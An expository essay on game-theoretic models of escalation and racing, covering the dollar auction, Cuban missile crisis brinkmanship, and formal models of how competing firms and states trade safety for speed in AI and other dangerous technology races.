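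Shubik's evidence for escalation in the dollar auction came from parties. He advised playing with a large crowd, when spirits were high and people weren't yet inclined to calculate, and reported that bidding did escalate once two people had bid. Those conditions help sell a dollar for more than it's worth, but the results don't show what people do when they think ahead.

Bidders who calculate perfectly needn't escalate at all. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, worked out the best strategy for two bidders with limited money. Suppose each has $2.50, both know this, and they bid for a dollar in nickels. A bid of $2.50 wins because neither can go higher. A bidder already at $1.55 gains by raising to $2.50, since the extra 95 cents wins a dollar. A rival with a lower bid would have to add a dollar or more, which isn't worthwhile, so a bid of $1.55 effectively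 wins. By the same reasoning, so does a bid of 60 cents, because raising it to $1.55 takes another 95 cents. The first player should therefore open at 60 cents and the second should stay out.

With more bidders, many outcomes are possible. In *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) found some equilibria in which two players bid away everything they hoped to gain, and others in which three players take turns leapfrogging each other and each keeps some of the gain. The seller takes in no more than a dollar on average in any of these equilibria, though a single auction may go well past that.

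Real bidders often pay more than this theory predicts. In *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions*, the economist Ned Augenblick studied more than 160,000 online auctions in which customers paid a fee for every bid, whether or not they won. The company's average profit margin was above 50 percent. In more than 2,000 auctions the prize was cash, and the company took in an average of 204 percent of the prize's face value. One possible reason is the sunk-cost fallacy, which leads people to continue because of what they have already spent. Large groups of strangers bidding online differ greatly from two governments in a crisis, but these customers were spending their own money.

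The analogy between bidding money and taking risks breaks down when someone quits. A bidder who stops at 95 cents still has to pay 95 cents. A careful bidder would ignore that money when deciding whether to continue, since it is gone either way, but many people find that hard. A government that backs down after surviving ten dangerous steps loses only what it would have lost by yielding at the start, so it has no earlier loss to recover. Surviving those steps is more likely to create a false sense of safety, as near misses did in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, and people may go too far in a crisis because the earlier steps seem to have done no harm.

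The dollar auction also always ends with someone getting the dollar, and the seller gains what the bidders lose. A nuclear war could destroy both the bidders and the prize, and most of the victims would have had no part in the bidding.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on October 22 and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly offered to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

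Dixit and colleagues treat the crisis as a game of chicken played over 13 days. Each day, either side can concede. If neither does, war may break out, and the probability rises each day. A side's payoff is 1 if it wins, −1 if it loses, and somewhere between 0 and −10 if there is nuclear war. Each side knows only its own payoff from war, and every value in that range is equally likely. Sides that would lose the most from war concede first, so the longer a side holds out, the tougher it is likely to be. One side in ten would never concede, because it considers losing worse than war.

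The daily risks used by Dixit and colleagues are informed guesses. They start at 1 percent on October 16. For the middle of the crisis they rely on Kennedy, who put the chance of war at 20 percent on the day the blockade began and is said to have later estimated it as "between one out of three and even". They raise the risk sharply on October 26 and 27, and set it at 100 percent for October 28, when a refusal by Khrushchev would have set American invasion plans in motion.

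*"We Haven't Got But One More Day"* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) estimated the total probability of nuclear war over the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis to be "as high as 60%", and the 2023 version still puts it near 60 percent. The paper also estimates a nearly 50 percent chance of war on Saturday, October 27 alone, if neither side had conceded earlier.

The 60 percent total appears to be a mistake, because the model's own assumptions imply a much lower figure. War can break out only while both sides are holding out, and a side that holds out beyond October 22 must have a cost of war below about 4.3. The chance that both sides have costs that low is 0.43 squared, or 18 percent, so the days after October 22 can add no more than 18 percentage points. The first week, when the daily risks were still low, can't account for the other 40 or so. Multiplying out the chances for all 13 days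 gives about 16 percent. If each day's calculation ignores concessions made more than a day earlier, the total rises to 58 percent, which may be how the error arose.

Even the lower figure depends heavily on how bad leaders are assumed to think nuclear war would be. A ceiling of 10 means that no leader considers nuclear war more than ten times as bad as losing the dispute. In a continuous-time version of the model, the total chance of war is 2(*M* − 1 − ln *M*)/(*M* − 1)², where *M* is the ceiling and ln is the natural logarithm.

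| Highest possible cost of nuclear war (losing the dispute = 1) | Total chance of war |
|---|---|
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 20 | 9% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% |

Dixit and colleagues report that ceilings from 5 to 20 made no substantial difference to their results, but the total risk falls from 30 to 9 percent over that range. The daily risks matter much less because, as Nalebuff explained, both sides hold out longer when those risks are lower. The model is more useful for showing how two frightened governments could keep going than for measuring how close they came to war.

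### Did the leaders control the risk?

Some of what happened fits the theory well. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell quotes, concluded that leading American officials accepted some risk of nuclear war and consciously used it to influence the Soviets. Khrushchev also responded to signs of weakness as the model predicts. On October 26 he offered to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. He then saw that the US Navy was enforcing the blockade gently and that an American columnist had suggested trading the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey. He now had more reason to think that Kennedy would give way, so he asked for the trade as well.

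But much of the danger came from people whom neither leader controlled. The US Navy mostly followed its standard blockade procedures despite instructions to be gentler. A local Soviet commander interpreted his orders too broadly, and his forces shot down an American plane. According to one account that Dixit and colleagues cite, a Soviet submarine captain who thought he was under attack ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. A signalman had got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight, so another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, was still outside and saw an American ship signal an apology. The captain then canceled the order.

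The torpedo doesn't fit the idea of risk as a bid, because the Americans didn't know the submarine carried it. It made war more likely without putting any pressure on Kennedy. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst working on the crisis, and his immediate superiors put the chance of war between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He later decided that senior officials had been right to put it much higher, and that his own estimate was too low because he hadn't known how far the leaders were losing control. A government that underestimates the danger this badly may take steps it would refuse if it knew the true risk.

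Dixit and colleagues accept much of this objection. They argue that some loss of control makes the threat believable, but that in the last two days it nearly became total. In their model, each side decides only whether to stay in the contest while the danger grows, and neither sets the daily risk. This is closer to enduring risk than to bidding with it.

Brinkmanship also works only if giving way reduces the danger. After Khrushchev announced the withdrawal, the American military chiefs still wanted to bomb Cuba. If Khrushchev had expected Kennedy to lose control of them, he would have had little reason to yield. In Powell's formula, yielding would then be almost as bad as disaster, so the highest risk worth running would approach 100 percent.

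## How much safety do racers give up to win?

Unlike governments practicing brinkmanship, racers accept danger only to gain speed or strength. Several formal models examine how much caution they will give up. In the simplest, each rival chooses its level of safety once, and the equilibrium determines how far safety falls.

### Safety depends on the size of the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The losing teams' safety levels don't matter, because those teams never finish their AIs.

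A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity, a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the harm from losing as a fraction of the harm from disaster, so a team that considers a disaster 100 times as bad as losing has an enmity of 0.01.

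The only drawback of safety in this model is that it lowers a team's score in the race. A team with no rivals would therefore choose complete safety, so all the risk comes from competition.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as

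*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have while staying ahead, so it sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up would overtake, because it would get almost 0.3 by doing so and only 0.25 by staying behind.

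A lead of 0.5 or more would make this race completely safe, and a tie would make disaster certain. Each team in this race chooses its safety level only once, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach the same point gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

### When ignorance is safer

Teams may not know their rivals' capability, or even their own. To compare these cases, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*. A team gains at most 1 point by giving up all its safety, so when *µ* is large, capability usually matters more than cutting corners.

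If no team knows anyone's capability, each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. The expected gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), again capped at 1.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses safety level *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, so the least capable teams cut safety the most. The table gives the chance of disaster in each case when enmity is 0.5.

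| Highest possible capability (*µ*) | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No one's capability | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | Only its own | 19% | 44% |
| 2 | Everyone's | 23% | 45% |
| 5 | No one's capability | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | Only its own | 3% | 1% |
| 5 | Everyone's | 10% | 22% |

With two teams, *µ* at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the three risks are 0, 33 and 42 percent.

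Information raises the danger. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, since it would rarely win anyway. If teams know only their own capabilities, though, the winner will be reckless only when every team is weak. If they know everyone's, the winner will be reckless whenever the runner-up is close behind, even if both are strong. When capabilities vary widely, a close runner-up is much more likely than every team being weak.

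Open information is sometimes safer than private information. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent if the teams know each other's capabilities and 78 percent if each knows only its own. Complete ignorance is the safest case throughout, but also the hardest to arrange. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because teams knew their resources but not how hard the task was.

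### How much does a small lead matter?

The result that a tie makes disaster certain depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for a race between two states. In its model, a state whose score is ahead by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 73 percent if it is 5, and 98 percent if it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

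For two equally capable states that know they are level, the equilibrium safety level is 2/(*me*), capped at 1, where *m* is decisiveness and *e* is enmity. With an enmity of 0.5, both states are completely safe if decisiveness is 4 or less. Their safety falls to 0.4 at a decisiveness of 10 and 0.2 at 20. They give up safety only when doing so gives them a good chance of winning.

Decisiveness also affects whether knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race riskier. When Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, open information was riskier than private information only above a decisiveness of about 6. At lower levels, two states that know they are close become careful again, while a state that only suspects it is behind still takes risks. Above 6, the difference in this example must eventually disappear as decisiveness rises, because Armstrong's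 formulas give a risk of about 49.5 percent in both cases when the higher score always wins.

These results suggest publishing capabilities early in a technology's development, when luck matters most, and being more careful near the end. They also suggest that hype is dangerous, because states that wrongly believe a small lead will settle the race will give up safety to get one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure, and they treat confidence about the research as a sign of it. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. Secrecy and spending grew as the estimates narrowed. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the US response to Sputnik as a case of open information in a close race. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first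 satellite, in October 1957, and the United States, which had let its own program slip, launched its own satellite four months later. Both stories fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. The outbreak of a world war also gave governments a good reason to keep bomb research secret.

The loser may also test a dangerous technology before the race is over. When both sides' safety levels affect the risk, each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it tends to be less cautious. Suppose neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 1, and both safety levels count equally. Two sides that would have chosen a safety level of 0.6 if only the winner's counted will instead choose 0.3.

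### The boldest rival sets the risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a different danger, in which every player develops a version of the same technology. The technology is safe up to some level of power and catastrophic beyond it, but no one knows that level. Each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its version, written as *x*. A higher *x* makes the technology more powerful, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that it exceeds the safe level. Because the safe level is the same for everyone, the chance of catastrophe depends only on the highest *x* that any player chooses.

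A player who is more cautious than the boldest rival therefore loses ground without making anyone safer. It does better by matching that rival, so in equilibrium everyone chooses the same *x*. (Polborn considers only equilibria in which players don't choose at random.)

If there is no catastrophe, a player's probability of winning the prize is its own *x*^α divided by the sum of everyone's *x*^α. The exponent α represents decisiveness, although its values aren't comparable with Emery-Xu and colleagues' *m*. A catastrophe is worth −1 to each player, losing is worth 0, and the prize is worth π.

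For a numerical example, let *x* range from 1 to 5 and let *F*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)/10. The most cautious choice is then perfectly safe, and the least cautious has a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. Let the prize be worth 0.5, half as much as a catastrophe costs. With *N* players at the same *x*, no one gains from a small further increase if

[(*N* − 1)/*N*²] × α × π/(1 + π/*N*) ≤ *xF*′(*x*)/(1 − *F*(*x*)).

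The left side measures the competitive gain from raising *x* by 1 percent, and the right side measures the resulting percentage drop in the chance of avoiding catastrophe. For two players, the condition becomes 0.1α ≤ *x*/(11 − *x*).

If α is 2, the lowest *x* that satisfies this is 1.83, with a risk of about 8 percent. If α is 5, it is 3.67, with a risk of about 27 percent. If α is 10, no value up to 5 is high enough, so the players run the full 40 percent risk.

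A player might gain from a large jump even when it wouldn't gain from a small one, so Polborn's full condition compares *x* with every higher level. Both restrained results meet this condition. At α = 5, a player who jumped from 3.67 to 5 would raise its chance of winning, if there is no catastrophe, from 50 to 83 percent. But the risk of catastrophe would rise from 27 to 40 percent, and the player's expected payoff would fall from −0.08 to −0.15. If both players had stayed at 1, each would have had an expected payoff of +0.25.

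The 8 and 27 percent figures are best cases. Everyone staying at 5 is always an equilibrium too, because a player who backs off alone only weakens itself. Polborn cites an argument that players would settle on the best equilibrium, but settling there requires them to trust one another not to go higher.

One player who values the prize highly can raise the risk as much as two. If both players valued it at 0.1, the risk at a decisiveness (α) of 5 would be about 2 percent. If one valued it at 0.5 instead, the risk would be 27 percent, the same as if both did, because the cautious player would take more risk to keep up. Even if both valued the prize at only 0.1, they would give up all restraint once α exceeded 35.

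Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar effect between governments. They suggest autocracies may mind a disaster less than democracies do. If so, a democracy racing against an autocracy will choose less safety than it would against another democracy.

### Errors of judgment

People can also take too much shared risk when they aren't competing. Suppose five laboratories each discover the same dangerous result and decide separately whether to publish it. All five want only what is best for the world, but publishing would do harm. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it should publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent.

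When any one member of a group can act for all of them, and each acts on its own judgment, the group acts more often than it should. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013).

In both the curse and Polborn's model, a single actor determines the risk for everyone, but for different reasons. In the curse, the laboratory that publishes has made a mistake, which the other four could prevent by sharing what they know. Polborn's players already agree on the odds, and sharing their estimates would change nothing because each would still want to win.

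The two problems can also combine. A racer who underestimates the danger will behave like one who badly wants the prize, and rivals who judge the danger correctly may still match its risk-taking. In the publishing example, by contrast, the four laboratories that judge correctly don't add to the harm.

### Do more rivals make things worse?

More laboratories make the unilateralist's curse worse, since each is another chance for a mistake. For races, the models disagree.

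In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that when the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster once it arrives. Dziuda explains that the firms "try to outpace one another" (UChicago Harris, 2026). Another reason is probably that a firm's own safety work matters less to it when another firm is likely to finish first.

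The model also has a critical number of firms. Above it, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose a rival will reach AGI if a firm stays out, with a 30 percent chance of a disaster in which every firm loses 100. Winning safely is worth 10. Winning the race then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100, or −23, while staying out has an expected value of −30 because the firm still faces the same risk of disaster. If entering doesn't change that risk, the firm is better off trying to win.

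Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. According to UChicago Harris, it can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each firm can then spend more on both speed and safety.

In Polborn's earlier paper, by contrast, two is the worst number of rivals. The table continues the example with a prize worth 0.5.

| Decisiveness (α) | Risk with two rivals | Five rivals, checking only small steps | Five rivals, checking jumps too |
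|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 27% | 19% | 21% |
| 10 | 40% | 36% | 38% |

With five rivals, a small increase in *x* is less likely to decide who wins. The catastrophe is just as bad for each player as before because, as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead". The increase therefore brings less benefit, but most of its downside remains.

Large jumps reduce this advantage. Under the small-step condition, five players at α = 5 could all settle at an *x* of 2.93. But a player who jumped from there to 4 would raise its chance of winning, if there is no catastrophe, from 20 to 54 percent, enough to slightly outweigh the added risk. Players stop gaining from such jumps only when the common level reaches about 3.06. Polborn's proof that two is the worst number of players uses only the small-step condition, but its conclusion still holds in this example when large jumps are allowed.

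The result depends much more on the assumption that all players face the same unknown line. Under this assumption, if one version of the technology is safe, every other version at the same level is safe too, so a fifth player adds no danger of its own. The ranking could reverse if each player's version could fail independently and players kept to the same levels. At α = 2, two players with an 8.3 percent risk each would then face a total risk of 16 percent, while five players with a 4 percent risk each would face 18 percent, even though each of the five is more careful.

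In Gan's model, each laboratory considers only its own share of the danger. If the industry's total hazard at a given pace is fixed, that share shrinks as laboratories join, so each races harder. Gan calibrates the model so that three racing laboratories have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which makes the chance 53 percent with two and 81 percent with four or five. If each laboratory instead has a fixed hazard of its own, each may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises with each added laboratory, up to five.

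| Model | What determines the danger | Effect of more rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's safety | Usually worse; better if teams know only their own capability and capabilities vary widely |
| Polborn | The boldest player's choice, with one danger line for all | Better beyond two |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety | Worse |
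| Gan | The sum of every laboratory's hazard | Worse |

The exception in Armstrong and colleagues' model is in the earlier table, where the risk falls from 3 to 1 percent when the number of teams rises from two to five. A reckless winner must be weak, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

Polborn's assumption fits a danger in the technology itself, such as an unknown property that all powerful AI systems might share. It fits laboratory accidents, theft and careless deployment much less well, because each developer can cause those separately. Even where the assumption fits, the safest number of developers in Polborn's model is one, since a single developer has no reason to leave the safe level.

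### When a laggard gambles

In Armstrong's model with open information, close races are always the most dangerous. But Stafford and colleagues find that when enmity is high, a racer who is behind but still has some chance of winning can be more dangerous than one who has caught up.

In one model, two states keep learning about a technology while each decides whether to wait, deploy a weaker but safer version, or deploy a stronger but riskier one. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and disaster −1.

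In a simplified case, a laggard is sure to lose unless it deploys now. The best version it can deploy has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, a 39 percent chance of winning and a 50 percent chance of failing harmlessly. If *e* is the laggard's enmity, deploying is worth −0.11 − 0.5*e* and waiting is worth −*e*, so it gambles if *e* is above 0.22. If it caught up, it could deploy something just as powerful that it understood better. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, this knowledge cuts the risk of disaster from 11 percent to 1 percent.

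The laggard waits if enmity is low or if its best version has little chance of winning. In these cases, catching up makes the race more dangerous because it gives the laggard a version worth deploying. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the finish. A runner who is hopelessly behind gives up, and one who is level may not risk getting caught cheating, but one who is a little behind can win only by cutting a corner. Armstrong's model leaves this out because each team's capability is fixed, so a team can't learn anything about safety by catching up.

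A race among three is safest with one leader and two laggards when enmity or the laggards' chance of winning is fairly low. When both are high, a three-way tie is safest.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds cases in which only the laggard takes the risk. Two states each choose whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In an outcome called "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake the leader.

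Armstrong's model can already represent a catastrophe far worse than losing, with a low enmity. Roussel and colleagues present this as what their extension of the model adds, but the new outcomes must come from other changes, such as the all-or-nothing choice. A leader who can only pause or race can't use part of its lead to be somewhat safer.

Better safety technology can also make a race more dangerous. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.3, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys while one is behind, as long as the riskiest deployment has more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard still waits. Below 17 percent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Lowering the risk from 21 to 16 percent can therefore raise the total danger. Further improvements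 reduce it, because the states are already deploying everything they can.

In Gan's model, laboratories speed up when safety research becomes more productive, but this cancels only part of the benefit. A 25 percent increase in productivity would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories kept the same pace. Because they speed up, it falls to 66 percent.

### What a single choice leaves out

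When rivals choose their speed only once, none of them can slow down in response to another slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, and in some equilibria both pause for a time.

A model in which racers choose their safety level only once also leaves out changes during the race. Decisiveness may rise as a technology matures, as Emery-Xu and colleagues believe it did for the atomic bomb, so a safety level that was stable early on may not remain stable. Rivals can also decide what to reveal. A leader might advertise its strength to discourage a laggard, or hide it to avoid starting a race.

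Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms deploy AI of uncertain safety either too early or too late. If being first is valuable enough, firms deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But each firm can also learn from what happens to a rival that deploys first. Firms may therefore wait for a rival to go first, and deploy later than they would if they were maximizing their joint profit.

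## When do racers stop, and does a worse catastrophe stop them sooner?

In a real race, each firm can see how far the other has got and stop at any point. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms. Each firm's technology advances at the same steady speed until that firm stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster could end all profits for both, but only while at least one firm is still advancing. The hazard rate depends on the more advanced firm's technology level.

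### The stopping rule

Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue for another month. Continuing would permanently raise its profits by 2 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of disaster. A 99 percent chance of profits that are 2 percent higher is worth slightly more than what the firm has now, so it continues. It stops once the chance of disaster, or hazard rate, at least equals the proportional gain in profit from advancing. The firm's patience doesn't affect this choice, because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of future profits.

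A firm's gain from advancing depends on its rival's position, and this sets two limits on the race. The lower limit, or floor, is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. By then the firm has most of the market, so it would gain little from a bigger lead. In this model, advancing is more profitable when competition is closer, so at least one firm always reaches the floor.

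The ceiling is the point where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and believed the rival would stay put. During a race this belief is too optimistic, because the rival is also advancing and will cancel the gain from moving ahead. At the ceiling, the hazard outweighs even the gain a firm would expect if its rival stayed put. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and will then have no reason to go on alone. So neither firm passes the ceiling, as long as each sees immediately when the other stops.

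In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms share a prize that grows at 0.3 per unit of technology. A firm at level *x* with a rival at level *y* gets a share of *e*^(γ*x*)/(*e*^(γ*x*) + *e*^(γ*y*)), where γ is decisiveness and is unrelated to the γ in Jones's calculations. For two firms at the same level, the proportional gain from advancing is 0.3 + γ/2. For a firm at level *t* whose rival is still at the start, it is 0.3 + γ/(*e*^(γ*t*) + 1). The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and rises as 0.2*e*^(0.4*t*).

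If γ is 0, the firms split the prize evenly whatever they do, and both limits fall where the hazard reaches 0.3, at a level of 1.01. If γ is 1, the ceiling is where the hazard reaches 0.8, at a level of 3.47. The chance of a disaster on the way to level *t* is 1 − exp[−0.5(*e*^(0.4*t*) − 1)]. In the last two columns of the table, the hazard is twice as high at every level.

| | Where the race stops | Chance of disaster | Where it stops with double the hazard | Chance of disaster |
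|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rivalry (γ = 0) | 1.01 | 22% | 0 | 0% |
| Floor with rivalry (γ = 1) | 1.91 | 44% | 0.94 | 37% |
| Ceiling with rivalry (γ = 1) | 3.47 | 78% | 1.73 | 63% |

With γ at 1 and the original hazard, both firms stop at the ceiling in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh computed, so they actually reach the 78 percent maximum. If the firms could decide together, they would stop at 1.01, because each gets half the prize however far they advance in step. At a discount rate of 10 percent, racing to the ceiling gives each firm an expected profit 31 percent lower than stopping together at 1.01, and 27 percent lower than if neither had started.

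A more likely disaster does stop these firms sooner. Doubling the hazard halves the distance they can travel and lowers the total risk. With an initial hazard of 0.8 or more, they wouldn't start at all.

A worse disaster stops the firms sooner only if their owners bear the extra harm. In the model, a disaster makes each firm lose all its future profits and nothing else. If the owners would also lose something they valued as much as those profits, such as their lives, they would stop when the hazard reached half the proportional gain. The ceiling would then be 1.73, with a 39 percent chance of disaster. But the firms ignore harm to everyone else, so a disaster that kills a billion outsiders deters them no more than one that only bankrupts them.

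### Nothing left to lose

These results depend on the danger being pure transition risk. With state risk, a firm that stops avoids adding to the hazard but doesn't remove the hazard that already exists. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firm then stops when its proportional gain falls to λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ is the hazard rate, λ′ is how fast the hazard rises as the technology advances, and *r* is the discount rate.

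A higher background risk can now prolong the race. With γ at 0 and a discount rate of 10 percent, the firms in the example still stop at 1.01. But if there is also a constant hazard of 0.1 from another source, they continue to 2.75. They expect to lose their profits fairly soon anyway, so they have less reason to protect them. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. With γ at 1, the race no longer has a ceiling, because two level firms always gain 0.8 by advancing and the right-hand side of the rule can't exceed 0.4.

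### When firms can't see each other stop

Firms may not learn right away that a rival has stopped. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's profits rise at a rate of 50 percent a year while it advances and fall at a rate of 25 percent a year while its rival advances. The hazard rate is 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within the first year. The discount rate is 10 percent.

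The danger is so high that each firm wants to stop immediately if the other does. If both stop, the outcome is worth 10 times a firm's current annual profit to each of them. If both race forever, it is worth 1.18 times that profit, and a firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.74 times. This is a stag hunt, and the firm that stops first has to hope that the other will notice and follow, because until then it loses ground while still exposed to the danger.

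If the average detection delay is longer than 15 years, both firms race until disaster strikes in one equilibrium and both stop in others. With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, although each would prefer the other to stop first and they may overshoot the ceiling while they wait. Fifteen years is very long compared with the race itself, which would last about a year on average before disaster struck. Slow detection alone is therefore not much of a threat in this example, if each firm is sure the other would stop once it noticed.

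Distrust is more dangerous. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be a fanatic that will never stop, whatever it sees. If each gives its rival only an 8 percent chance of being willing to stop, faster detection can make matters worse before it makes them better:

- With an average delay of more than about 2.3 years, the firms may race forever, but two willing firms can also agree to stop on the same day.
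- With a delay between about 2.3 years and 7 months, willing firms race forever in every equilibrium.
- With a delay of less than about 7 months, one willing firm can gain by stopping first, in the hope that the other will follow.

Faster detection undermines the agreement to stop on the same day because each firm is tempted to keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped. Waiting for confirmation is too dangerous when it takes years, but worth the risk when it takes only one. Both firms then keep racing, and neither ever gets the confirmation. Much faster detection solves this problem by reducing what a firm loses if it stops first.

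Even with instant detection, two willing firms at the same 8 percent level of trust have up to a 30 percent chance of racing forever. If trust is below about 5 percent, they always race forever.

These levels of trust are low only because racing in this example is almost certain to be fatal within a few years. When racing is less dangerous, the firms need more trust to stop. Suppose the hazard is instead 10 percent a year, advancing raises a firm's profits at 5 percent a year and cuts its rival's at 2.5 percent, and the discount rate is 5 percent. Even with instant detection, the firms race forever unless each sees at least a 16 percent chance that the other is willing to stop.

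### When firms can slow down

The firms in this first model can't start again after stopping. If they could, threats to resume might keep them racing past the ceiling or lead both to stop well before it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later model by the same two economists, lets firms change speed at any time.

It also adds a safety threshold, the level of capability that existing safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. There is a risk of disaster only while at least one firm is above the threshold, and this risk continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. Firms that advance as fast as the threshold are "pacing".

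Suppose that racing at top speed raises a firm's profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and that the threshold moves at half the top speed. When both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 10 percent a year, and when both pace, by 5 percent. Suppose also that the hazard is the same at any level above the threshold. There are then three possibilities:

- If the hazard is below 5 percent a year, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not. The extra 5 points of growth outweigh the danger, so both firms prefer racing.
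- If it is between 5 and 10 percent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down.
- If it is above 10 percent, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of circumstances is not. A leader that slows to the threshold's speed gives up 10 points of growth, half of the 20 it gets by racing. It will do so for a while to avoid a hazard higher than that, even if its rival keeps racing.

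Greater danger again favors restraint, and so does faster safety research. If the threshold moved at 90 percent of the top speed, the cutoffs would fall from 5 and 10 percent to 1 and 2 percent, because racing would bring little extra growth. But if the firms are already far above the threshold, they keep racing instead of pacing themselves, because waiting for it to catch up would take too long and be too dangerous.

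The mildest hazards lead to the worst outcome in the long run. At a hazard of 4 percent a year, the firms race forever, and the chance of disaster reaches 63 percent within 25 years and approaches certainty after that. An agreement between the firms wouldn't help, because both prefer racing to pacing.

Firms may also have more powerful systems in-house than the ones they sell. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this as a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it, during which rivals can't see the system. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag and build a lead before rivals respond. The table shows how long the lag can be before the temptation to do this makes pacing impossible, using the same numbers and a discount rate of 15 percent.

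| Yearly hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing is never an equilibrium |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 7% | 4.7 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |
| 9% | 14 years |
| 10% or more | Any length |

The lags are long because profits grow slowly, by at most 20 percent a year. If all the yearly rates were ten times as high, as in a faster-moving technology, the 2.1 years would shrink to about two and a half months. Joint racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag, so prompt disclosure makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

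### Does a shared loss cancel out?

Tan, by contrast, finds that a worse catastrophe doesn't stop racers sooner, at least in the final stage of a race to AGI. In Tan's model, the first player to deploy AGI wins the prize. A disaster would harm a player equally whether that player came first or second, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision to stop.

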